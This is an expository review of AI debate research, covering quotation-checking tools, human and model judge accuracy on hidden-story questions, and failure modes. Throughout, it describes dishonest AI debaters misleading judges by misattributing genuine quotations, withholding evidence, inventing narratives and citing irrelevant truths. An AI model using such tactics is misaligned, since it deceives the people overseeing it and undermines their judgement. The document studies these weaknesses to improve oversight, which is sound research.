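*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) applied the same restriction to text. Each answer option had its own agent, which could only select sentences from a passage. The questions came from two collections of English exams for Chinese students, RACE, which has four options per question, and DREAM, which has three and uses dialogues. Teachers had written the wrong options to be plausible. The judge was BERT, an early language model, which the researchers had trained to answer such questions. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge and chose the one that most favoured their answer, while others learned to predict the judge's output. Neither method required information about which answer was right.

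Perez and colleagues then replaced the model with people, who saw the question, the options and one sentence from one agent. The table shows how often they chose the agent's answer, for the most persuasive agent on RACE and a strong one on DREAM.

| Evidence shown | Agent's answer is right | Agent's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RACE, no sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| RACE, one sentence | 74.6% | 31.1% |
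| DREAM, no sentence | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| DREAM, one sentence | 82.5% | 34.6% |

On RACE, seeing the agent's chosen sentence raised support for right answers by 22 points and for wrong answers by 15, so it widened the correct answer's lead by only 7 points. On DREAM, it widened the lead by 33 points. A single genuine sentence can therefore be almost as useful to the wrong side as to the right one, depending on the texts. Perez and colleagues stress that the RACE agent succeeded more than twice as often with correct answers as with incorrect ones, but people who saw no sentence already chose the correct answer more than three times as often as any given wrong one.

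For example, one RACE passage explains that many big fires start through carelessness, mentions a lighted cigarette thrown from a car, and adds that damp hay can catch fire by itself. The question is what causes many big fires. Each of the four agents found a sentence that convinced people of its answer when they saw only that sentence. People who read all four sentences together chose carelessness, the correct answer.

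That pattern mostly held. With the best agents, people who read one sentence from each agent, about a fifth of the passage, scored 73.2% on RACE and 83.8% on DREAM. People who read the full passage scored 82.3% and 93.0%. The sentences closed 69% of the gap between reading nothing and reading the full passage on RACE, and 81% on DREAM.

Much of this gain came from simply showing people relevant sentences. When a simple program picked the sentences most similar to the question, without arguing for any answer, people reached 69.7% and 79.1%. Three of the eight competing agents did worse than this program on RACE, and five did worse on DREAM. A different agent did best on each set. With only 100 questions per set, a lead of four or five points for the best of eight agents could be luck.

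Selected evidence also helped a weak AI judge with texts that were too long for it. Perez and colleagues trained BERT only on short passages and tested it on passages of about 30 sentences. It answered 40.2% of questions correctly with no passage, 44.1% with the full text, 44.7% with random sentences, and up to 50.2% with sentences that competing agents had chosen. On passages as short as those in its training, the agents' selections made almost no difference.

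The agents could exploit BERT's flaws, too. On a question about the former name of a Chinese tower, two agents swayed the model with sentences that didn't support the agents' answers. Perez and colleagues suggest that showing sentences for several answers at once guards against this, since the model can compare the misleading sentence with real evidence.

### From pixels to words

When debaters can only reveal pixels, the judge does all the interpreting. Once they can describe what they see, the liar no longer has to fit its case to the true image. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) stages debates in which models describe an image to a judge who cannot see it. The paper warns that an eloquent model can lead the judge to a false conclusion by inventing descriptions, and proposes giving the judge a partial view of the image.

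Irving and colleagues had tried a compromise with human players. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They may say anything, including lies, but each can reveal one real pixel. If the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the liar might answer that it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue above and below the spot, and the dispute narrows until the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel. The honest player usually won in informal play, but Irving and colleagues published no formal results. They often limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, because a detailed lie takes effort to construct.

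Revealing a pixel shows the judge only its colour. If both players agree that a patch is dark, but one calls it a nose and the other calls it fur, revealing it doesn't help the judge choose between them. The digit game avoids this problem because the judge learned from labelled images which pixels go with which digit. For most questions in language, nobody can train a judge on the evidence so directly.

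A debate can keep some of the pixel game's discipline by presenting the evidence before the argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) does this with detective stories, in which one model accuses the culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect. In the first two of six turns, each debater presents preselected facts that favour its side and is told not to interpret them or accuse anyone. The debaters make their accusations in the next two turns and their rebuttals in the last two.

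Soon after the digit result appeared, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called it promising but asked whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can still judge well when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception. The pixel debates can't answer either question, because every pixel is checked in advance and the players can't say anything persuasive about it.

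## Quotations checked against a hidden text

Debaters arguing about QuALITY stories can comment on the evidence they show, unlike the players in the pixel game, so the judge reads verifiable messages and cheap talk in the same paragraph.

### How the check works

Khan and colleagues describe their version of the tool closely enough to follow a single quotation through it. In Oda's case, the honest debater's line from the court letter would go through these steps:

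1. The debater puts the line between two tags that mark it as a quotation. Its instructions tell it to do this with every quotation, and warn that the judge will deduct points for any that fail the check.
2. The program strips the punctuation from the line and from the whole story, and turns every letter into lower case.
3. It searches the story for the line as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds the string, it marks the quotation as verified. If it doesn't, it marks it as unverified. It ignores anything that the debater has put in ordinary quotation marks without tags.
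5. The judge reads the marked text, with instructions to trust only verified quotations. For human judges, the screen shows these in green and unverified ones in yellow.

From the second round on, the debaters see the marks too, and their instructions encourage them to point out when the opponent hasn't quoted anything.

The check requires an exact match, so a quotation fails if it has one wrong word or skips part of a sentence. An earlier form of the tool appears in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which accepts that the tool will mark innocent mistakes the same way as invented quotations.

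A pass guarantees little more than that the quoted words appear in the text. Since the program discards punctuation, a neighbour's question "She saw the storm coming?" would still pass if quoted as the statement "She saw the storm coming." The mark also doesn't show who speaks a line of dialogue, or when in the story.

### Getting the judge to use the marks

Marking quotations as verified or unverified helps only if the judge uses the marks, and model judges at first did not. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by altering finished transcripts. They removed the tags from one debater's quotations, or changed its verified marks to unverified ones, and had the judge decide again. With their first set of instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater they discredited, so it was giving unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones.

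They then explained the system more explicitly and reminded the judge of it when it reasoned about its verdict. After that, accuracy was high when they discredited the liar's quotations and low when they discredited the honest debater's, as it should be. They still list a tendency to believe unverified quotations as a bias of model judges.

Kenton and colleagues adapted these judge instructions for their own debates about hidden articles, including the warning not to trust unverified quotations.

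### The main test

Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. In the final trial with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, played every debater and consultant. Each debate had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote at the same time. The researchers instructed them to open with the context a reader new to the story would need, attack the opponent's case in the second round and defend their own in the third.

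The researchers asked for about 100 words per argument and rejected drafts shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Consultants could write up to 300, so a full transcript had at most 900 words in both debate and consultancy. These limits matter because GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, favoured longer arguments even when they were worse.

Before each turn, the honest debater and the liar each wrote 16 drafts. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge had not seen the story, picked each debater's most convincing draft.

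The human judges came from a hiring platform. The researchers trained 30 people for a week on easier questions about magazine articles, then gave them a week of hard questions without showing the answers. They kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts well. They did not select on accuracy, because the experiment is meant to imitate a situation in which nobody has the right answers.

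In the test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, each about a different story. They judged a new transcript each time and stated their confidence, but never learned whether they were right. In half of the set-ups, the judge could question the models between rounds. In the other half, the judge read a finished transcript, and for consultancies another copy of GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions.

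| | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 48% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After debate | 88% | 76% |
| With the full story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

Debate made both human judges and the model judge 28 points more accurate than they were alone. The truth advantage in debate was 76 points with human judges and 52 with the model. In consultancy it was 56 points with human judges but only 8 with the model, which believed consultants arguing for the false answer almost as often as those arguing for the true one.

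The model judge closed about 62% of the accuracy gap between knowing nothing about the story and reading it. For people, the share is between 70%, if careful readers would score 100% on these filtered questions, and 97%, if they would score 89%.

#### How firm the figures are

The human baseline of 60% comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so some of the 28-point gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two sets. The comparison with consultancy is cleaner because the same judges used both procedures on the same 47 questions. Debate's advantage was clear when the judge only read the transcript (p = 0.001) and barely significant when the judge could ask questions (p = 0.048). Even so, the 953 verdicts cover only 47 stories, so they provide less information than verdicts on 953 different stories would.

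Other runs gave similar results. Khan and colleagues refined their design in smaller experiments with different questions and various GPT-4 models and word limits. In these, people chose the right answer in 86% to 92% of the debates they read without taking part, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. In a run on 400 questions with model judges, the ranking was the same and debate recovered 60% of the gap. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small course project by Fleming, repeated the comparison without optimising the debaters for persuasion and again found that debate could help.

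The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Keeping only the verdicts from finished debates that judges gave with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Pooling the votes of several judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Letting the judge ask questions did not change accuracy in debate, which surprised the researchers.

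The update by Radhakrishnan reports a smaller gain, from a simpler debate between versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and could quote as much as it liked. On 500 questions held out of training, a model judge was right 73.1% of the time before training and 77.7% after it. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time at both points. The arguments therefore added about 6 points before training and 11 after. There was less room for improvement than in the main test, where the model judge alone did no better than chance.

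#### Newer models

All these results are for models from 2023, and current models are far more capable. Later studies with newer models also changed the set-up. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) keeps the QuALITY questions and the hidden text, but uses model judges and studies how debating strategies evolve. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate before human judges, but the debaters had no text that the judges lacked. Elasky and colleagues used problems that the judge can see in full.

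None of the three tested people as judges of current models that quote from a hidden story, so the 88% still describes how well people judge debaters from late 2023. Today's models should be better at finding the right passage, which helps the honest side most, but they are probably also better at lying.

### Most wrong verdicts came from badly chosen quotations

In the final test, human judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all of these transcripts, along with the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and recorded what had gone wrong. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

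| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Share of wrong consultancy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the true answer chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The honest debater did not properly answer its opponent | 26% | – |
| The true answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread something or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |
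| The judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |

In the typical failed debate, the honest debater didn't use a line from the story that proved the true answer or refuted one of the liar's claims. Often it repeated a quotation from an earlier round instead. If better quotations had prevented every error of this kind, the judges would have been right in about 96% of debates. That is an upper limit, since some of these errors also had other causes. The researchers also knew the right answer when they looked for better quotations, which made them easier to find.

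Dishonest consultants could also mislead the judge by leaving out evidence. In one story, nobody in town has heard of a character called Haron Gorka, and the judge had to decide why. The true answer is that he is a visitor from another star. The consultant argued that he was using a false name, and quoted a post office worker and the police, who didn't know him. The judge twice suggested other explanations, including the right one, and the consultant responded by quoting more townspeople who had never heard of him. A character who travels with Gorka says in the story that they have been visiting star systems for centuries. The consultant had no reason to quote that line, but an opponent in a debate could have. The judge chose the false name with 55% confidence.

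Judges can sometimes do without an opposing debater by asking for the evidence that should exist if a claim is true. Another consultant claimed that a character named Conners was angry with an employee because a senator had scolded Conners over the employee's conduct. The judge asked for the passage where this happened. The consultant admitted that the text contains no such confrontation and that it had inferred one, and the judge rejected its answer with 85% confidence. The judge was sceptical in the same way as Milgrom's buyer, who treats missing evidence as bad news. This worked because the false answer relied on an event that the story would have shown, whereas Gorka's judge had no such event to ask about.

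The quality of quotations also helps explain why an earlier study found no benefit from AI debate. Michael and colleagues used the same kind of hidden story, with people as judges and either people or AI models as debaters. Judges were right after 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a person. With AI models, they were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, too close to tell apart. The AI debaters quoted less than half as densely as the people, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

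More rounds of debate do not make up for poor quotations. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debate for up to six rounds with language models as judges, the judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The strongest judge stayed about as accurate in longer debates, while weaker judges got worse. The researchers suspect that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on, and that an honest debater who found the best passages would stop the decline.

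### Quotations without arguments, and arguments without quotations

The results described so far don't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments around them. To separate the two, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of the debate with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. Debaters could only quote in one version, only argue in another, and do both in the third, as in the main test. The researchers also ran the same three versions of consultancy.

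The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Accuracy with the usual mixture was in between, but much lower than with quotations alone, so adding arguments to quotations made the judge less accurate. The researchers conclude that any free use of language helps the side with the false answer.

One failed debate from the human trial shows how this can happen. In the story, two aliens meet in Tangier and explain why they have come to Earth. Paul is looking for meat for his people, who find humans delicious. The narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The question is what Paul is doing there.

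The honest debater quoted Paul's speech about meat. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's speech about tourists and attributed it to Paul. Both quotations passed the check because both appear word for word in the story. Only the attribution was false, and no program checked it. The honest debater objected that the narrator had made the speech about tourists, but supported this only by quoting Paul's speech again, three times in all. The judge remarked that neither side had shown a verified "said Paul", and chose the tourists with 55% confidence, partly because the dishonest debater's quotation was highlighted as genuine.

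A better quotation would probably have been the passage a little further on that would have settled it, where the narrator describes Paul frowning and complaining that such tourism could spoil good meat. That line puts his name right next to his interest. In a debate with only quotations, the liar could not have credited the tourist speech to Paul, and the honest debater could still have shown that line.

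An honest debater can also correct a false claim about an accurate quotation by quoting the right passage. In another story, a boy called Eddie goes prospecting for uranium with his friend Teena. The dishonest debater claimed that Eddie taught her about isotopes on the hike, and quoted the lesson accurately. The honest debater then quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain isotopes at dinner, after the hike. The judge chose the true answer with 85% confidence.

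These cases suggest a general reason why commentary helps the liar more. A passage that plainly supports an answer needs little explanation, while one that supports it only under a strained reading needs someone to supply that reading. As an invented example, suppose the honest debater's quotation moves the judge's log-odds by 2 units towards the truth, and the liar's moves them by 0.5 the other way. A judge who started undecided and saw only the quotations would be 82% confident in the true answer. If both debaters then explain their evidence, and this adds 0.2 units to the honest quotation's effect and 1.2 to the liar's, the totals become 2.2 and 1.7, and the judge's confidence in the truth falls to 62%. The judge's confidence in the truth falls whenever explanation adds more to the weaker evidence.

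*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. So even if a procedure forces every report to be accurate, a debater can still lead the overseer to an interpretation that serves the debater's own purposes.

Some of the difference between the versions may simply come from how much of the story the judge saw. Arguments in the main test were limited to 150 words, enough for about one paragraph and one quotation, so any commentary left less room for quoting the story. If the debaters who could only quote had the same limit, their judge saw more of the text.

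The comparison also used a model as judge, and people may respond differently. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire during the preparatory experiments, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. If that is accurate, removing the arguments might improve people's verdicts less than the model's. People who haven't read a story also need some account of it to make sense of a line of dialogue. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main test because a mixture of arguments and quotations is more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

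Without quotations, the judge hears only cheap talk, from which she can in theory learn nothing if the debaters lie well. The researchers limit their own results to debates in which the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater with the false answer could "simply create an alternative narrative" in which that answer is right. For example, the debater arguing for the storm could invent a harbour master who warns Oda the night before the sale. The honest debater could reply that the story has no harbour master, but the judge could not tell which of them was lying.

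## What quotations cannot prove: absence, whole-text claims and selective truth

Oda's story has no harbour master, but an honest debater who says so has no passage to quote as proof. Some true answers depend on what the text leaves out or on what it means as a whole, and a liar can defend some false answers using only genuine quotations.

### Showing that something never happens

Suppose the question is whether Oda's son, Tomas, ever learns how she paid his fine, and the correct answer is that he never does. The debater assigned this answer can't prove it with a quotation, because no sentence in the story records a conversation that didn't take place. The opponent, who says that Tomas does find out, would need only one passage, such as a neighbour telling him about the boat.

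The honest debater can therefore shift the burden of proof by challenging the opponent to quote that scene, and a sceptical judge can count a failure to do so against the opponent. This inference is sound only if the opponent searched well, because it may have overlooked the scene.

Suppose half the questions of this kind are about stories that contain the scene, and let s be the chance that the debater who needs the scene finds and quotes it when it exists. The scene always goes unquoted when the story lacks it, and goes unquoted with probability 1 − s when the story contains it. If nobody quotes the scene, the probability that the story lacks it is therefore 1/(2 − s). A judge who answers "never" unless somebody quotes the scene is always right when the story lacks it, and right with probability s when the story contains it. Her overall accuracy is (1 + s)/2, so the truth advantage is s.

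| Chance that the debater finds the scene (s) | Judge's belief in "never" after silence | Judge is right overall | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 75% | 50 points |
| 80% | 83% | 90% | 80 points |
| 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 95 points |

All the errors are on questions where the scene exists but the honest debater missed it. The calculation also assumes that when the scene doesn't exist, a dishonest debater can't pass off another passage as the scene.

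Nobody has measured s directly, but debaters clearly miss evidence. Poor choice of quotations was the most common fault in the failed debates that Khan and colleagues examined. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem in debates between skilled people. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence when it was needed. Both findings describe only failed debates, so they don't give a value for s.

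Today's models are probably better at searching, and a debate gives them the easier half of the task, finding what is in the text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had language models compare a document with an edited copy. They were good at spotting added material but scored more than 50% lower, on average, at spotting missing material. *AbsenceBench* attributes the difference to how the models work, since they can attend to words but not to a gap.

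The weakness persists when the missing item is a fact rather than a line of text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave model judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it. Some notes contained an added or altered statement, and others lacked one fact from the consultation. Each flawed note had an intact copy, and the researchers measured how often the judge scored the flawed one lower, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing facts. Rewording the instructions and letting several judges vote didn't solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped.

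Fox and colleagues explain that a model can check for a named fact, but the question "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check. Similarly, in a debate about Tomas, the opponent has to find the scene, so nobody has to confirm that it appears nowhere in the story. This helps less when the scene is subtle. If Tomas only stares at an empty mooring and goes quiet, a debater has to understand the moment to find it.

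#### Missing evidence and hidden evidence

A consultancy has no opponent to present contrary evidence. Khan and colleagues explain that in the 74% of wrong consultancy verdicts where a dishonest consultant withheld the key evidence, the judge could hardly tell whether the consultant was hiding contrary evidence or none existed. The people who played consultants for Michael and colleagues learned to exploit this. When a judge asked for evidence for the other answer, a dishonest consultant could reply that the story had none.

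Honest consultants suffer from the same ambiguity. When GPT-4 was the consultant, people judged correctly 87% of the time when it argued for the false answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the true one. Michael and colleagues suggest that people can recognize a badly told lie, but may never resolve their doubts about an honest consultant.

A judge also can't infer anything from an opponent's silence if the opponent had no turn to reply. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates between people, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so nobody could answer the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues propose requiring judges to wait at least one more round in both situations.

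### Tone, theme and cumulative weight

In a hypothetical novella of forty scenes, a clerk mocks the mayor he works for in thirty scenes and is kind about him in ten. Two debaters argue over whether the clerk admires or despises the mayor, and each can quote from up to three scenes. Both can easily find three, so the judge sees three scenes on each side, much as the judge of the nine coins could see equal numbers of heads and tails.

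Passing the burden to the opponent doesn't help settle whether the clerk despises the mayor, because both sides can always find something to quote. A single scene, kind or mocking, isn't enough to decide it. Both sides can even use the same line. The clerk writes that no man ever opened so many bridges, which reads as praise unless the judge knows that the mayor has opened the same bridge four times.

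Some of the failures that Khan and colleagues catalogued are probably of this kind. In 26% of wrong debate verdicts, the true answer was difficult to show with quotations, and in 14% it was only implicit, so the judge would have needed large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Their reported error rates imply about 58 wrong debate verdicts in total, so these percentages represent roughly 15 and 8 debates, and one debate can be in both categories. The categories also don't separate questions about tone from questions about absence.

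These shares don't measure how often debate fails on such questions, because Khan and colleagues didn't label the debates that ended well. Their filter for unambiguous questions also removes many disputes about interpretation, so an ordinary set of questions about literature would probably contain more such disputes.

Judges can do well on questions that depend on several passages. Michael and colleagues used only questions that readers had marked as requiring more than a sentence or two of context. In debates between people, their judges did well after seeing an average of only 3.5% of the story. Only 4% of the wrong verdicts involved an answer that was implicit in the story, though another 8% involved slight differences in meaning.

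Michael and colleagues worry more about what they call inductive knowledge, such as expert intuition or knowledge of a language, which someone picks up from many examples and may be unable to explain briefly. In much the same way, a reader who has finished the novella knows that the clerk despises the mayor but might struggle to name the sentence that shows it.

When the quotations are evenly balanced, a good judge should remain uncertain. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether model judges do this by giving them claims with evidence for and against, and letting them answer "conflicting". The instructions told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side. Four recent models still picked a side on 21% to 48% of 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models recognised the conflict in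 about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu did not manage to check independently. If the habit carries over to debates, a model could read three scenes on each side, notice that they balance, and still give a confident verdict.

### True quotations that mislead

In another invented story, a mill burns down, and the question is whether the miller's brother, Lorens, set the fire. The dishonest debater quotes him accurately: "I'll put a torch to this place before winter." But Lorens is joking about a shed full of rats, and in the next sentence his wife tells him to get a cat. The honest debater can correct the false impression by quoting her reply.

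Suppose, though, that he says the line in earnest during a quarrel, and over the following chapters sells his horse and then his furniture to keep the mill running. The context that corrects the quotation is spread across the story, and no single line outweighs the threat. The judge would have to accept a description of those chapters or read much of them.

Michael and colleagues report a debate about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a spy story, sells small arms to two Cubans. The true answer is that he wants scapegoats for a plan of his own. The other debater argued that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted what he says at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is genuine and seems to answer the question. After the opening statements, the judge gave the false answer a 70% probability.

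The honest debater quoted later parts of the story, which showed that the Cubans had been arrested and complained that a Russian had framed them, and that Pashkov had taken their invoice and left it in a stolen car. The judge moved to 60% for the true answer and then to 99%, noting that the honest side's evidence all came later in the story and that the opponent hadn't contested any of it. In a consultancy on the same question, where one person defended the false answer, the judge got it wrong.

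The order of events mattered in this debate because Pashkov's later actions showed that what he said at the sale was a pretence. Michael and colleagues' screen helps by listing the debaters' quotations in the order they appear in the story.

### An experiment with a few checked claims

If true statements can mislead, letting a judge confirm a few of them may not help her. One experimenter tested this in 2026, and Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes* is a later request for funding to repeat and extend the work.

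The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, covering their politics, history and unresolved problems. He generated 106 questions that required combining several facts about a world, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. Each question came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model from 2024, had access to the description and argued for three rounds. He ran three debates per question, for a total of 318.

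Neither judge saw the description. One was the same 70B model as the debaters, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The debaters had no quotation tool. Instead, the judge could pick statements from the debate and ask an oracle, a third copy of the 70B model that had the description, whether the text supported them. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, by the number of questions the judge could ask.

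| Judge | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8B model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. The last figure in the top row comes from only 39 debates. A judge with the first column's 1.9% error rate would make no mistakes in 39 debates nearly half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that twenty checks are better than none. The small judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could also be due to chance.

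In the first column, the larger judge was right 98% of the time after hearing only cheap talk. It could have learned nothing from that talk if the liars had been skilled, but they weren't. In the one published exchange, the dishonest debater accepted its opponent's main fact, that the country's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output, and merely called it misleading. Because the liars were so weak, the checks could correct only about six wrong verdicts but could overturn 312 right ones.

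To see how the checks did their damage, the experimenter read the debates that a judge had got right without questions and wrong with them. He found two main patterns:

- The judge asked about a statement by the honest debater that was true or roughly true, and the oracle called it false. For example, the description records that a body called the Directorate paid a penalty of 200 units of iron, and doesn't mention a dispute. The judge asked whether the Directorate had paid "without dispute", and the oracle answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed". This pattern accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.
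- The judge asked about a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took the confirmation as support for the dishonest side. This accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors.

The Directorate case is another failure involving absence, this time by the checker. The irrelevant truths are more like the problem with selective quotation. In Oda's story, a judge who uses her one question to ask whether Oda owns a barometer will hear "yes" and may lean towards believing in the storm.

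Manifund's applicants attribute the first pattern largely to the design of the oracle. They say both patterns may be artefacts of the set-up, and plan to test a better oracle and stronger models. The experimenter expects the second pattern to weaken as judges become more capable, though he doubts it will disappear even at human level. People may also behave differently from an 8B model. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker model judges made no comparable gain in most settings.

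### Longer quotations and rules about proof

Michael and colleagues let debaters quote up to 250 characters per turn, about forty words. They chose this limit after pilots in which debaters didn't always use longer limits and struggled to build a coherent argument under shorter ones. At two turns a round, quoting an average-length story in full would take about 55 rounds.

A larger allowance helps most when the missing context is close to the quotation, as with Lorens and the rats. It helps only gradually with the mayor, because the judge needs to see a large share of the scenes to assess their balance. It hardly helps with absence, because a judge who has read nine tenths of the story still can't rule out that the scene is in the rest.

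Results so far suggest that extra length brings modest gains at most. Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with ones of 300 to 350 words. People's accuracy varied by only six points across all the study's experiments with finished debates, including that one. But those limits applied to whole arguments, and nobody varied the space for quotations alone.

A rule about who has to prove what takes up no space in the debate. The instructions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), like those that Khan and colleagues wrote, include deductions for unverified evidence and encourage debaters to point out an opponent's unsupported claims. Such a rule works well against a debater who invents a harbour master. But if the judge applies it mechanically, it also penalises a debater who truthfully says that Tomas never finds out.

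Michael and colleagues describe a cautious fallback in which the judge decides only when one side has given positive proof. They acknowledge that it is less powerful than the 2018 proposal, where an opponent's failure to refute a claim can count as proof of it. Under the fallback, the judge would never decide the question about Tomas.

It makes more sense to put the burden of proof on whichever debater says that something is in the text. That settles the question about Tomas as well as the opponent's search allows, but it also lets liars phrase their lies as absences. A debater arguing for the storm could write that the story never mentions a court, a debt or a fine, and the honest debater may need three quotations to answer that one short sentence.

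The judge can discourage this by treating one exposed falsehood as a reason to distrust the debater's other claims. Michael and colleagues' judges usually did so without being told to, deciding strongly against any debater caught in an obvious lie. But this can also count against honest debaters who make mistakes. In 8% of the wrong verdicts in debates between people, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

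No rule of this kind helps with the mayor, because both debaters can easily meet the burden.

### Passages on request and summaries open to challenge

Selective quotation works because the debater chooses what the judge sees, so an obvious remedy is to let the judge choose. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments developed several ways of doing this, mainly against consultants:

- They asked for the text on either side of a quotation.
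- They named line numbers, sometimes at random, from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't touched.
- They asked for evidence against the other answer, because a request for evidence in its favour is easier to brush off.

Asking for random passages works well for questions about tone. If the judge sees five of the clerk's forty scenes, picked at random, most of the five will be mocking about 91% of the time. A sample that small is much less useful for questions about absence. If exactly one of the forty scenes shows Tomas learning the truth, the sample will include it only one time in eight.

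Giving judges more control has had discouraging results so far. In Khan and colleagues' trials, questioning the debaters didn't help human judges, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions during the debate. Questions seem to matter more in consultancies, where there is no opponent. Model judges were more accurate in longer consultancies, which Khan and colleagues attribute to judges growing more sceptical as the questions accumulate.

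The debaters may also be unable to show the judge a whole passage. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge twice asked to see the whole scene of the sale. It was longer than the quotation limit, so the debater sent fragments and the judge never read it in full. A program that fetches the passage, without counting it toward either debater's limit, would solve this. It wouldn't help in the fictional worlds, where the judges could check any statement they liked and often chose the wrong ones to check.

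A summary of the whole text that the opponent can challenge comes closer to settling the question about the mayor. One debater could list all forty scenes, with a line on each and its place in the text, and the opponent could dispute any entry and have a program show that scene. To make the kind scenes look like the majority, a liar would have to misdescribe at least eleven of the thirty mocking ones, and the opponent would need to expose only a few of these. Scenes whose tone is open to argument would remain a problem.

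Judges in Michael and colleagues' study found it useful to ask AI debaters for a summary of the full story, because models arguing for the wrong answer sometimes gave away the right one. Michael and colleagues attribute this to how developers had trained the models. Such summaries may not stay useful, because a model that was better at lying would leave out the decisive scene.

Fox and colleagues' model judges did badly at catching omissions like that one. Even their best method, a single prompt that lists the facts and then checks each one, flagged only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the complete ones. Both of their working methods failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. An opponent in a debate has an advantage over these judges because it already knows what to look for. The debater arguing for the fine would look for the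 court letter in the summary and notice at once if it was missing.

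## Judges who can read the source, and the difficulty of the question

A judge who can ask for any passage nearly has the whole text. Once she has it all, the debaters no longer control what she sees, and debate is useful only if it helps her more than reading alone. In the earliest debates about QuALITY stories, judges had the text for a short time, and the debaters' arguments didn't help them.

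### Ninety seconds with the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three passages from the story of up to 250 characters each. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if it was correct and $0.50 if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

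The 194 judges came from a crowdworking site. They had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on the screen, and clicking on a quoted passage took them to its place in the story. Depending on the condition, they saw only the story, the story with both sides' passages, or the story with the passages and the arguments.

The table shows how often the judges were right. Its rows group the questions by which readers found the wrong option tempting when Pang and colleagues built the collection: those with under a minute, those with unlimited time, or both. About half the questions are in the top row.

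| Who found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and passages | Story, passages and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

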